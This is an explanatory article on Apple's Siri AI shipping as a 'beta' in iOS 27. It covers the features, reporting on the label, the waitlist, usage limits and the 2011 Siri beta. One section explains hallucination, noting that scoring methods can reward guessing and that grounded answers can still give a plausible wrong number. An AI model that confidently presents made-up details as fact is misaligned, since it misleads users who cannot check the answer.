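# The "beta" label on Siri in iOS 27

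## What is the new Siri, and what does "beta" mean on finished software?

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple builds into the iPhone and most of its other devices. It answers or carries out requests that users speak or type. On September 14, 2026, after a summer of public testing, Apple released iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's operating system, as finished software. But it labeled the main new feature, a rebuilt Siri called Siri AI, a "beta". Apple (2026) announced that Siri AI was "now rolling out as a beta in English", with five more languages to follow in October.

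"Beta" ordinarily means a pre-release test version. Apple used the label for Siri AI, a feature it was shipping to the public in an operating system it had declared ready.

The Siri that came to the iPhone in 2011 worked roughly by turning speech into text, matching the text to one of a fixed number of request types (set a timer, call a contact, give the weather) and running the corresponding command. This works well for requests like setting a timer, but a request that fits none of the types tends to end in a list of web links. Siri AI instead uses large language models, programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text to continue a text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same kind of model. Apple built Siri AI on Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features first released in iOS 18 in 2024.

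### What Siri AI does

Apple had promised personal context for longer than any other addition. It lets Siri AI use a person's messages, emails, photos and other data to answer a request. When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on June 8, its examples included finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also use data in other companies' apps, but only if the developers have connected those apps to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

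Siri AI also has what Apple calls onscreen awareness, which lets a user ask about whatever is on the screen. Someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can discuss with Siri what to bring and then have it put a recipe in the Notes app. Siri AI can perform more of these app actions than the old Siri could, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. It also answers general questions with current information from the web (Apple's example is where to see the next solar eclipse), and the user can ask follow-up questions. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

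Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot. Personal context is more unusual, because the phone already holds the messages and photos that a user would have to upload or connect to a separate chatbot. It is also where a wrong answer is hardest to spot, since someone who asks for a confirmation number does not remember it.

That request makes a good example to follow from start to finish. Apple has not published a step-by-step trace of it, but Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, described the parts of the system to reporters on June 8. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* gives his words at length. From that description, the steps would go about like this:

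1. The user, standing at a reception desk, asks for the confirmation number of tonight's hotel. A model on the phone turns the speech into text.
2. The text goes to the System Orchestrator, the software that coordinates everything else. It works out what information the request needs and which model should handle it.
3. The answer lies in the user's own mail, so the orchestrator consults the Spotlight Semantic Index, a searchable index of personal content that stays on the phone. "Semantic" means that the index works by meaning as well as by exact words, so it can turn up an email headed "Your stay in Lisbon" that never uses the word "hotel".
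4. A language model gets the question together with the email and writes a reply. For an easy request this model can run on the phone. For a harder one the orchestrator turns to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that the device does not handle itself. Apple says that these servers do not store the data and that nobody, Apple included, can see it.
5. Another model on the phone reads the reply aloud.

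A question about current events goes through what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service, an information source the company has built over several years. To save the number in Notes, the orchestrator uses the App Toolbox, which gives it access to actions inside apps.

Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), so many phones that can run the rest of iOS 27 can't use it.

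### Where the models run, and Google's part in them

Apple Intelligence uses five models. Two run on the device and three run on Private Cloud Compute, which uses Nvidia chips in Google's data centers for the most capable model. All five came from Apple's collaboration with Google. Apple refined four of them on the outputs of Google's Gemini models, and it describes the fifth, the most capable, as similar in quality to the best Gemini models.

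Press accounts of this relationship differ, partly because the companies' own wording has shifted. In a joint statement of January 12, Google (2026) and Apple wrote that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". By June, Federighi was telling reporters that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers, and no Google Search. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) concluded that Google's contribution was distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* approvingly cites a nearly opposite view from Jason Cross of Macworld, that four of the models are customized versions of Gemini and the fifth is essentially Google's standard model with different training data. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story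 isn’t Siri* takes a middle position, describing the models as Apple's own and much of the infrastructure as Google's.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Federighi ruled out the models that Google gives its customers, but not the possibility that Apple reworked a starting point supplied by Google. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple wrote only that it had drawn on "the technologies behind" Gemini, which fits either reading. Gemini's outputs certainly went into four of the models, but whether any of the five began as a copy of Gemini is not public. Siri AI is not Google's assistant under another name, and its error rate may not match Gemini's.

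### An iOS beta and a beta label

In its original sense, a beta is a test version of a program that the maker gives to people outside the company before release. These people own different devices and use the program in ways its makers did not expect, so they find faults that the staff missed. Once the maker has fixed enough of the faults they report, the finished product replaces the beta.

Apple tests its operating systems this way. An iOS beta is a pre-release version of the whole system. Developers could install the first iOS 27 beta on June 8, and public volunteers could install theirs in July, following the schedule in MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). OS X Daily's *iOS 27 Announced for iPhone & iPad, with New Siri AI* (2026) explained that new builds would come every few weeks over the summer until the system was good enough for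 everyone. Anyone who installs an iOS beta accepts some risk to the entire phone, including calls, the camera and banking apps. The beta period for the first release of iOS 27 ended on September 14.

A beta label is the word "beta" attached to a single feature, and it can remain after the operating system is finished. Apple planned to release Siri AI this way from the day it was announced. In *WWDC26* (2026), its overview of the new software, Apple promised Apple Intelligence with iOS 27 "this fall" and listed Siri AI separately, to arrive "as a beta later this year". On September 9 the company confirmed that the label would remain at the public release, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026).

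A person who updated an iPhone on September 14 got a finished operating system with one feature that Apple still called a beta. That feature was off at first, and users had to join a waitlist to get it, according to AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026). Anyone who disliked the result could go back to the older Siri, now named Siri Classic.

The two senses are easy to confuse because both applied from June to September. In July, Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More* described Siri AI as the main attraction of the first public betas, so its early users were trying a beta feature inside a beta system. If Siri AI froze on one of those phones, the fault might have been in Siri AI or in the unfinished iOS around it. A complaint from October about the finished release is better evidence about Siri AI itself. The same overlap occurs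 with later updates. In October, Apple was testing version 27.2 of tvOS, the operating system of its Apple TV box, and said the update would bring Siri AI "in beta" to older models, MacRumors reported. Finishing tvOS 27.2 ends the test of the system but doesn't remove the beta label from Siri AI.

An iOS beta ends when that version of iOS is released, but a beta label on finished software has no set end. Apple set no date for removing Siri's label when it announced Siri AI in June.

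### Why language models state false things

Ordinary beta testing looks for bugs, which are faults with a definite cause in the code that a programmer can find and remove. Siri AI can have many of these, but language models are also prone to a different kind of fault called hallucination, in which they present a false statement as fact.

It comes from the way these models produce text. To choose each word (or part of a word), a model calculates how likely every option is, given the text so far, and picks one of the likely ones. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the text that people have written. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. That hardly matters for the capital of France, because the correct answer is also by far the most common one. But for a fact that appeared once in the training text, or never, the model still produces something of the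 right form, such as a believable date or a surname that suits the country.

Developers then train the model further by scoring whole answers. This helps, but it can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose guesses are right one time in five averages a fifth of a point by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training on such a test favors guessing.

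Siri AI looks up the email before giving a guest's hotel confirmation number, because no amount of training would put that particular number into the model. Engineers call this grounding. It makes the task much easier, since the model mostly has to copy, but the model can still give the wrong number. The index might return last year's booking, or the model might mistake the loyalty-card number in the same email for the confirmation number. If the search finds nothing, the model may write a number anyway. Each time, the guest at the desk sees a number of about the right length, with no sign that it might be wrong.

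Better models and better grounding make false answers rarer, but no developer has eliminated them. This makes the end of a beta harder to define for Siri AI than for a calendar app. Apple can confirm that it has fixed a crash, but it can only measure how often false answers occur and decide what rate is acceptable.

### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple first shows a Siri that uses personal context |
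| March 2025 | Apple announces a delay |
| Spring 2026 | iOS 26.4 comes out without the rebuilt Siri |
| June 8, 2026 | Apple announces Siri AI, and developers can test it |
| September 14, 2026 | Apple releases iOS 27, with Siri AI as a beta |

The 2025 delay, which Apple said happened because Siri was not ready, also led to a lawsuit against the company. The missed spring 2026 date was different because Apple had never announced it. The press had reported iOS 26.4 as an internal target, but Apple had publicly committed only to 2026, as MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026) pointed out at the time. The September release met that commitment.

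The new Siri was also a larger product than the one Apple had shown in 2024. According to Axios' *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul*, the June 2026 demonstrations largely followed the old plan, with Siri drawing on personal emails and photos. Apple had since added chatbot-style conversations and a separate Siri app to that plan.

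## What did the May 2026 reports say, and were they right?

Nearly everything the public knew in advance about Siri's beta label came from Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg and writes Power On, a weekly newsletter that often describes unannounced Apple products. In the May 17, 2026 issue, three weeks before Apple's annual developer conference, WWDC, he described a planned Siri app that could delete old chats automatically. He also wrote a few sentences about the word "beta", and his forecast about the label came true.

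### What Gurman reported and what he inferred

9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026) and Sellers's *Apple’s upcoming ChatGPT-like Siri will have auto-deleting chats* (2026) both quote the passage at length, in identical words. Two of Gurman's claims were about software that already existed. He stated flatly that Apple's internal test versions of iOS 27 marked the rebuilt Siri as a beta and had a toggle for leaving the Siri beta. He did not say in the passage whether he had seen these versions himself or heard about them from someone who had, so readers had to rely on his record. TechRadar's *Here we go again* (2026) judged him right about Apple "more often than not".

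The rest was a forecast. Gurman saw a "strong chance" that Apple would take the same approach in the developer betas and even in the fall release. His reason was that WWDC was so close. That is a good reason to expect the label in the first developer beta, which Apple usually releases within hours of the conference's opening presentation, because the software would have changed little since the middle of May. It is a much weaker reason to expect the label in September, since Apple still had four months to improve Siri or decide that the word looked bad, and removing it from a settings screen takes little work.

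The label alone was also weak evidence that Siri would still be called a beta at release, since all of iOS 27 was an unfinished test version in May. The toggle was better evidence, although Gurman did not cite it as evidence. Apple would have less reason to let customers leave the beta if it expected to drop the label before release. Still, it might have built the toggle for employees, who would want a reliable assistant for tasks such as setting alarms while they tested the new one.

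Gurman concluded that Apple "could still brand the new features as unfinished" after a two-year delay. "Unfinished" was his interpretation of the "beta" label, and much of the later coverage repeated it.

Other sites repeated the forecast with different degrees of certainty. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) kept the "strong chance" for the developer beta but used only "potentially" for the public release, which is more cautious than Gurman's wording. AppleInsider's *Revamped Siri may launch in beta despite two year delay* (2026) was less cautious than Gurman. It said at the start that Siri "will still be beta software" on arrival, and added "if true" only several paragraphs later. That statement turned out to be correct, but in May it was one reporter's estimate of what Apple would do in the fall.

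The sites also differed on the toggle. AppleInsider wrote that switching it off would bring back the existing Siri. 9to5Mac was unsure whether it would be separate from the existing switch for all of Apple Intelligence. A separate toggle would matter to anyone who dislikes the new assistant but wants to keep other features, such as the writing tools.

### The June follow-up

Gurman returned to the subject on June 5 in a preview of WWDC, quoted in iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27's New Siri*. He reported that Apple had labeled the rebuilt Siri both "beta" and "preview" internally, and inferred that the company would not market it as fully finished software at release.

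This added a little to the May report, because it suggested that Apple had not changed its mind in the weeks since. It came from the same reporter, so it was not independent confirmation.

The new item was a possible waitlist for people who wanted to try the features. Gurman based this on precedent, since Apple had used a waitlist when it launched Apple Intelligence in 2024. He did not claim to know of one in the test software. iDrop News noted that Apple had used two waitlists that year, one for the first features in iOS 18.1 and another for the image generators in iOS 18.2.

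MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) presented the waitlist as a consequence of the beta label. Gurman had only mentioned them together, and neither requires the other. Apple could release a beta to everyone at once, or use a waitlist for a finished feature because its servers could not handle everyone on the first day.

iDrop News added some guesses of its own. It expected developers to face a waitlist too, and it called an English-first release "a safe bet", probably in US English only. It doubted that the rebuilt Siri would be ready for the first developer beta the following week.

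### How other sites read the label

The May articles mostly had the same facts but compared them with different things. Three judged the label against the time Apple had already taken. MacRumors wrote that the label would show customers that the overhaul was "essentially unfinished", then recounted the 2025 delay and the lawsuit that followed. The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* called the possible beta launch perhaps the most revealing detail in Gurman's report. AppleInsider said the move would not inspire confidence.

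9to5Mac was much calmer about the label. It wrote that Apple had released new features as betas before, including Apple Intelligence itself. By June, MacRumors had moved some way toward this view. It wrote that the label might frustrate people after so many delays, but noted that the original Siri had been a beta for two years.

The harshest reading was PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026), an opinion piece on a phone news site. It describes the old Siri as half-finished software for most of 15 years, with or without a label, and says anything harder than setting a timer is still a gamble. It therefore calls putting the label back "more of an admission" than a return to an earlier practice.

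PhoneArena also says the admission is convenient for Apple. If the new assistant hallucinates, disappoints people or looks poor beside Google's, Apple can reply that it warned them. The article calls this "a graceful out" and compares the toggle to a customer service script that Apple has written in advance. It contrasts Apple with Google, which had just unveiled Gemini Intelligence without a beta label. Those features can book rides and fill shopping carts on an Android phone.

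PhoneArena took its information about the label from Gurman's newsletter, so its article is commentary on his report about Apple's test software, not a second source for it. The other articles also relied on Gurman's report, so the half a dozen headlines about a Siri beta don't corroborate it.

The piece is more convincing about the excuse than about the admission. Fifteen years of trouble with the old Siri are poor evidence about a replacement that works differently and that the public had not yet tried. The comparison with Google was also premature. PhoneArena credited Google with "just shipping", but that same month The Next Web wrote that Android 17 "will ship with" Gemini Intelligence. PhoneArena also counted iOS 26.4 and 26.5 as missed dates for the new Siri, although Apple had promised neither.

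If a beta label is a useful excuse, Apple has a motive to put it on a good assistant as well as a bad one, so the label reveals little about what Apple thinks of the product. PhoneArena could be right that Apple wanted an excuse but wrong that Apple was admitting anything. It is also unclear whether that excuse would satisfy a disappointed user or a court.

### The label's earlier history

Some of the coverage confused the label's age with the time since its removal. PhoneArena wrote of "a 13-year-old Siri label" and said under its headline that iPhone users had not seen the word in 13 years. The label was 15 years old. Apple put it on the first Siri in 2011 and kept it there until iOS 7 in 2013, as the article explains further down.

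Apple Intelligence shipped with a "beta" label in iOS 18 in 2024, as 9to5Mac pointed out, so iPhone users had not gone 13 years without seeing the word on a finished iPhone system. iDrop News also described the first Apple Intelligence releases as "stamped" with it.

It is less clear whether the 2024 label covered Siri. Both sites attach it to Apple Intelligence as a whole, and neither mentions a separate label on Siri. But Apple presented some changes to Siri as part of Apple Intelligence that fall, including a new look and the option to type requests, so iOS 18.1 users could reasonably have thought that at least those parts of Siri were in beta. The older functions, such as timers and calls, had been out of beta since 2013, and there is no sign that Apple put them back. PhoneArena seems right that the label had not returned "to the assistant" since iOS 7, if it means a label on Siri by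 name, but its broader claim about what iPhone users had seen is wrong.

### What happened

Apple confirmed the beta on June 8, three weeks after Gurman's newsletter. In the press release introducing Siri AI, Apple wrote that developers could test the features starting that day and that the features would be available "as a beta to users later this year".

That sentence did not fully settle whether Siri AI would carry the beta label in the fall release. Apple's words would still have been accurate if Siri AI had been a beta in the summer's public tests and lost the label in September. The doubt remained until Apple's confirmation on September 9, five days before the release.

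Gurman had also inferred that Apple would not market the assistant as fully finished. This was barely right, because someone skimming Apple's long press release could easily have missed that the product was a beta. Apple used the word "beta" for Siri AI twice, both times in sentences about availability. Elsewhere it called Siri AI "profoundly more capable" and credited it with "state-of-the-art understanding and reasoning".

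The label also appeared in the developer betas. On Apple's developer forum, a tester started a thread titled *iOS 27 Beta 1* to complain that an iPhone 17 was still running the old Siri after the tester had accepted the offer to try the new one. The tester mentioned that the settings had changed to "Siri (Beta)". This is one person's account, but the tester was complaining about something else and had no obvious reason to invent the wording.

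There is less evidence about the toggle. *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI* (Christoffel, 2026) explained how to join from the first developer beta but not how to leave. The finished iOS 27 lets users return to Siri Classic, as AppleInsider had expected the toggle to do, but it is unclear whether developers had that choice from the first day.

Gurman was most tentative about the waitlist, but it was among the first of his predictions to come true. Christoffel found it in the settings on June 8, the day of the announcement. In August, MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that the public would also face a waitlist. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* reports that after the release, some people got Siri AI at once and others had to wait.

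The guesses by iDrop News were fairly accurate. Developers did have to queue, and English did come first, though Apple's announcement covered devices set to English and did not specify American English. The site was too pessimistic about the first developer beta, which included Siri AI.

Gurman's May newsletter also described a separate Siri app and a new way to open the assistant by swiping down from the top center of the screen, according to The Next Web. Apple announced both in June. This makes it more likely that he also had good information about the internal test versions, which outsiders cannot inspect.

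His estimate of a "strong chance" is harder to grade, because one correct forecast cannot show whether the true odds in May were nine in ten or six in ten. Apple had also recently used the beta label for Apple Intelligence, so the forecast was less daring than some headlines suggested.

| Gurman's prediction | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong chance" of a beta label in the developer betas | It appeared in the first one | A tester's report of "Siri (Beta)" in *iOS 27 Beta 1* |
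| "Strong chance" of the label in the fall release | Siri AI came out as a beta on September 14 | Apple's announcement that day |
| "Strong chance" that the toggle would last as well | Users of the finished system can leave the beta; unclear for the first developer beta | The Siri Classic option in iOS 27 |
| Apple would not market the new Siri as fully finished | Correct, though the announcement gave the beta little prominence | Apple on June 8: "as a beta to users later this year" |
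| Possible waitlist | Developers met one in June and the public in September | Christoffel for June, Engadget for the public release |

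## What does the beta involve for someone using iOS 27?

Installing iOS 27 does not replace the older Siri. TechRadar's *Got iOS 27 but can't find the new Siri?*, published the day after the release, was written for people who had updated, tried to have a conversation with Siri and found that it still passed them to ChatGPT or showed a page of web links. The update immediately switches on other Apple Intelligence features, including new photo-editing tools, so it was easy to assume that the new Siri had arrived too and was no better than the old one.

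### Getting Siri AI

After the update, the iPhone asks whether to enable Siri AI, according to Engadget. Anyone who declines can do it later:

1. Open Settings and tap Siri.
2. Tap the invitation to try the new version. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* gives its wording as "Try Siri AI (Beta)".
3. Read a screen about the new features, then tap Join Waitlist and Continue.
4. Wait for a notification. Until it comes, the Siri page in Settings shows the status "Joined Waiting List".
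5. Go back to the same page, where an option to try the new Siri has replaced that status.

The third step comes from Cult of Mac and the last two from iGeeksBlog. Both described the summer test versions, so the wording may differ slightly in the final version. If the phone still needs any AI models, it downloads them in the background.

After the change, the old full-screen Siri animation disappears, and a field marked "Search or Ask" opens from the Dynamic Island, the black area around the front camera. The Siri app appears, and the Camera app gets a Siri mode.

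### The word "beta" and warnings about errors

People mostly see the word "beta" in Settings, before they have used the assistant. It also appears on Apple's support pages, but not in the headline of Apple's September 14 announcement, "Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant, is here".

Apple does little in these places to explain what "beta" should mean to a user. It introduces Siri in the guide's setup instructions as an assistant that helps people get answers and get things done, and the two notes there cover privacy and the need for an internet connection. For help when Siri doesn't work as expected, Apple links to an article called "If Siri isn't working on your iPhone or iPad", which sounds like it's about an assistant that fails to respond. Someone who got a confident wrong answer might not think to look there.

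Apple also has a support page for the new version of Apple Intelligence. It covers devices, storage, languages and usage limits in detail, with nothing about false answers. The Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, which apply to Siri AI, are similar. In them Apple reserves the right to change, suspend or remove any feature without notice, but the accuracy of answers does not come up. Neither does the word "beta": Siri AI has the same usage terms as the features that Apple considers finished. (These terms supplement the longer software license, which is a separate document.)

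Cult of Mac describes the setup screen as an explanation of the new features. The screen may also include a warning about mistakes that the site didn't mention, so it is not certain that setup gives no warning. But someone could carefully read the setup instructions, the support page and the usage terms and learn that Siri AI is a beta without learning that it might make up details such as a hotel confirmation number.

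### The waitlist

The waitlist that developers met in June also applied to volunteers who installed the public test version in July, as Gizmodo explained.

In August pdfu, a member of the MacRumors forums, looked through the seventh test version and found the waitlist system Apple was preparing for the public release. MacRumors reported that the system would show each person an estimated wait, which Apple could change from its own servers according to demand and capacity. Apple can therefore speed up or slow down the line without a software update, and the estimated wait can get longer if more people join than Apple expected.

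Server capacity is the most likely reason for the waitlist. PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* says Apple reportedly used the summer waitlist to estimate the server capacity it would need for requests that the phone can't handle alone. Many requests seem to need a server. Tsai (2026), in the blog roundup *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes Andrew Cunningham, who reviewed macOS 27 for Ars Technica and found that most Siri requests failed when he switched off his Mac's internet connection. If most requests need a server, each person Apple admits adds to the load, and a waitlist lets Apple admit people at a rate its servers can handle.

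In the comments under the MacRumors article, pdfu gave another reason for the list, that Apple wants to spread out the downloads because each device needs more than 10 GB of model data. This may be part of the reason, but the evidence is weaker. Apple Intelligence comes with iOS 27 even for people who haven't joined the list, so many phones download large models anyway. In *iOS 27 beta 3/4* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, an iPhone 15 Pro owner found 6.78 GB of Apple Intelligence data on a phone that still could not use Siri AI. The list was not delaying the download, at least on that phone.

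Reports of how long people waited during testing vary a lot:

- PhoneArena's writer installed the first test version right after Apple's June presentation and waited less than an hour.
- Cult of Mac's writer joined within an hour of the release and also got in quickly, but later found people waiting more than a week.
- Engadget gives a range from a few minutes to a few days.
- MacRumors puts the longest waits at up to a week, and PhoneArena at a couple of weeks.

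These are anecdotes, and people who waited two weeks are more likely to post about it than people who got in quickly. Joining early seems to have helped.

There are no good figures for how long people waited after September 14. According to pdfu, people who already had Siri AI from the summer did not have to join the waitlist again. That would probably have shortened the wait a little for everyone else.

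The iPhone 15 Pro owner on the developer forum still did not have Siri AI on September 15, a day after the release. One day is not a long wait, but the same phone had also failed to get access during the summer tests. The owner's logs suggested that the phone was refusing access immediately, without trying to enroll. If so, this was a bug, and waiting longer would not have fixed it. An ordinary user can't easily tell a broken enrollment from a slow queue.

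### Leaving the beta

Cunningham found that Mac users can opt out of the Siri AI beta and use either Siri Classic or no Siri. Either choice returns Spotlight, the Mac's search feature, to its earlier design. Apple Intelligence as a whole "can't be turned off".

iPhone users have the same choice about Siri. In its user guide, Apple tells people to open Settings, tap Siri, and tap Turn Off Siri at the bottom of the page. Those who want the old assistant back, rather than none at all, then tap Turn On Siri and Use Siri Classic. This is less direct than the toggle Gurman described in May, and someone looking for a button marked "leave the beta" may not find it. Apple does not say here whether someone who later changes their mind has to join the waitlist again.

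iPhone users may also be unable to turn off Apple Intelligence, but the evidence is weaker than for the Mac. Apple writes on its support page that the new version is "automatically available on eligible devices as part of the operating system", and gives no instructions there for turning it off. This is consistent with Cunningham's finding that the Mac has no switch, but a lack of instructions is weaker evidence than a reviewer's report.

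Leaving the beta changes less than some people might hope. A person who goes back to Siri Classic still has the other AI features, such as notification summaries. Apple also keeps its older Writing Tools available for people who don't have Siri AI's help with writing. Apple says the models behind all this take up to 14 GB on the iPhone Air and on the iPhone 17 Pro and later models, and up to 8 GB on other supported iPhones. Tsai quotes Howard Oakley, who writes about the Mac's inner workings, as saying the figure for Macs is likely around 30 GB. Since Apple Intelligence stays on the device, opting out of Siri AI probably won't free much of that space.

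### Limits on who can use it, and how much

Several other restrictions came with Siri AI. Apple does not give the beta as the reason for any of them.

| Restriction | Who it affects | Apple's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Owners of iPhones older than the 15 Pro | The requirement covers all of Apple Intelligence |
| Language | Everyone not using English, until October 26 | None, beyond a promise to add languages quickly |
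| European Union | iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch users | The Digital Markets Act |
| Mainland China | Users of all Apple Intelligence features | Regulatory requirements |
| Daily use | Everyone, though a subscription raises the limit | The features depend on models running on servers |

iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but not all of them get Siri AI. Among those that do, only some get the more expressive voices and better dictation, which need Apple's largest on-device model. Of the phones on sale in June, Apple limited that model to the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max.

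The language limit is the one most closely connected to the beta, because Apple announced them together, saying that Siri AI was rolling out "as a beta in English". It was also the first limit to be eased. At its September 9 event, Apple named French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish as the next languages, 9to5Mac reported. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, found all five in a developer test version two days after the public launch. They reached the public with iOS 27.2 on October 26, when ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026) covered the Japanese release. The rest of Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, counting the two forms of written Chinese separately, so Siri AI still lacked German and Italian, among others.

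**European Union.** The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators' reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same features safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. Apple said the European Commission refused this and every other proposal. This account comes only from Apple, which had an interest in making the regulators look unreasonable.

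The beta label does not explain why Siri AI is missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple planned from the start to offer it to EU customers on the Mac and Vision Pro, and would have kept it off those too if it thought the assistant was too unfinished for Europeans. Apple Watch users in the EU miss out because the watch version needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple gave no date for the iPhone and iPad release in the EU.

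Apple Intelligence doesn't work on phones bought in mainland China. On a phone bought elsewhere, it is unavailable only if the owner is in mainland China and also has an Apple account registered there, so an American on a business trip to Shanghai should be able to keep using it.

**Daily use.** On September 9, MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported that Apple had confirmed a daily limit for Siri AI and that users will later be able to pay for more. Image generation and some photo editing have the same kind of limit but no beta label, so the cost of running large models on servers is a better explanation for the limit than the beta. Apple doesn't say how many requests are allowed, only that limits vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and how busy the system is. Someone who reaches a limit has to wait before using that feature again.

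Apple's pages conflict on whether the limits have started. The page about the new Apple Intelligence says Siri AI is already "subject to daily usage limits", while the page about the limits says Apple will introduce them "in the future". *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) may explain the difference. It lists daily limits, with tiers for subscribers to iCloud+ (Apple's paid storage plans), among the additions to a November test version. Apple seems to have announced the limits at launch and built much of the system for them afterwards. If Siri still has the beta label when that system is released to the public, Apple will be charging people for extra use of a beta.

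### Where the label stands in December 2026

The latest finished version of iOS 27 appears to be 27.2. *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026) reported its release on October 26, alongside updates for Apple's other devices. Apple was still testing iOS 27.3 in mid-November.

The label remained after Siri expanded to more languages. Apple's support page still used the name "Siri AI (Beta)" in early November, and no headline in Apple's newsroom through November 13 announced the end of the beta. Apple could remove the word from a settings page without a press release, so the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that the label remains in December. Apple has given no date for removing it.

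Meanwhile, Apple has kept expanding Siri AI. On October 13, it announced a new Apple TV and a new HomePod mini that support it, and the November test version of iOS 27.3 lets Siri use a person's Health data and read a full webpage in Safari.

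## How long do beta labels last, at Apple and elsewhere?

Apple has kept the beta label on released features for anywhere from two to 23 months. The first Siri kept it the longest, and is the obvious comparison for Siri AI because each was the main attraction of its year's iPhone software.

### The first Siri beta

Apple introduced Siri on October 4, 2011, with the iPhone 4S, the only phone that could run it at first. In its press release, Apple (2011) called Siri "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". The word "beta" appeared near the end, among the prices and sale dates, in a sentence about which languages Siri would support. Apple placed the word similarly when it announced Siri AI 15 years later.

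Apple's speakers said more at the launch event. A 2013 order in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, a lawsuit some buyers later brought over the Siri ads in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes them. The presenter warned that "You can't ask it everything and it's not perfect." At the end, another Apple representative said "beta" meant the company would "add more languages over time and more services".

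This narrow definition fits an assistant that covers too little. Someone who heard only that part would expect Siri to fail in Spanish but to understand a simple question in English.

Apple soon used the word more broadly, to explain gaps in Siri's search results. Late in 2011, users noticed that Siri had trouble finding abortion clinics. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the head of the abortion-rights group NARAL that the omissions were unintentional and that Apple was finding things to improve "as we bring Siri from beta to a final product", according to his letter, printed in Mediaite's *Apple Responds To Siri’s ‘Issues’ With Abortion Clinics*. A spokeswoman gave The New York Times nearly the same explanation, which *Siri's abortion info flap* (2011), an article on Phys.org, summed up as "Blame it on Beta". In the same article, Norman Winarsky, one of Siri's founders, gave a different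 explanation. He pointed out that Siri got its business listings from other companies' web services, so Apple might not have known what was missing. If he was right, finishing Siri would not have been enough to fix the problem.

Outside observers suggested another motive, that Apple needed recordings of people talking. MacRumors' *Apple Sued over 'Misleading' Advertising in Siri Depictions* (2012) gave this as the reason for the beta, and Gruber (2011), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, thought it was part of the reason. Speech recognition software learns from recordings matched with transcripts, and needs many of them to cope with different voices and noisy places. Gruber also quoted Benoit Maison, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM for nearly six years, recalling a saying in the field, "there is no data like more data". The need for recordings explains Siri's early release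 better than it explains the label, because Apple could have collected the same recordings from an assistant it called finished.

Meanwhile, Apple advertised Siri heavily. Seven of its ten iPhone 4S television commercials were only about Siri, according to the same court's second order in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014). In one of them, "Rock God", a guitarist asks how to play various songs and Siri promptly shows the chords. A Huffington Post blogger repeated the commercial's seven requests word for word, and only two worked the first time. The commercials carried the disclaimer "sequences shortened". The buyers complained that most of the campaign never mentioned a beta. Gruber doubted that mentioning it would have helped much, since to most people who saw the ads "the word beta means nothing at all". He was still glad that Apple had released Siri when it did, despite its rough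 edges.

In early 2013, an impatient writer at Cult of Mac asked how long Siri's beta test would last. The technology had begun as a Pentagon project in 2003, then became a private company's app and later went to Apple, so the writer calculated that Siri was 10, 6, 3 or 1.4 years old, depending on the starting point. The beta test lasted about another half year.

### Why the label came off

Apple removed Siri's earlier beta label without announcing it. Shortly before iOS 7 came out on September 18, 2013, it deleted "in Beta" from a sentence at the bottom of its Siri web page. 9to5Mac printed the old and new versions in *Nearly two years after launch, Siri seems to exit ‘beta’*. Apple also took down its Siri FAQ, where it had promised to keep improving the beta.

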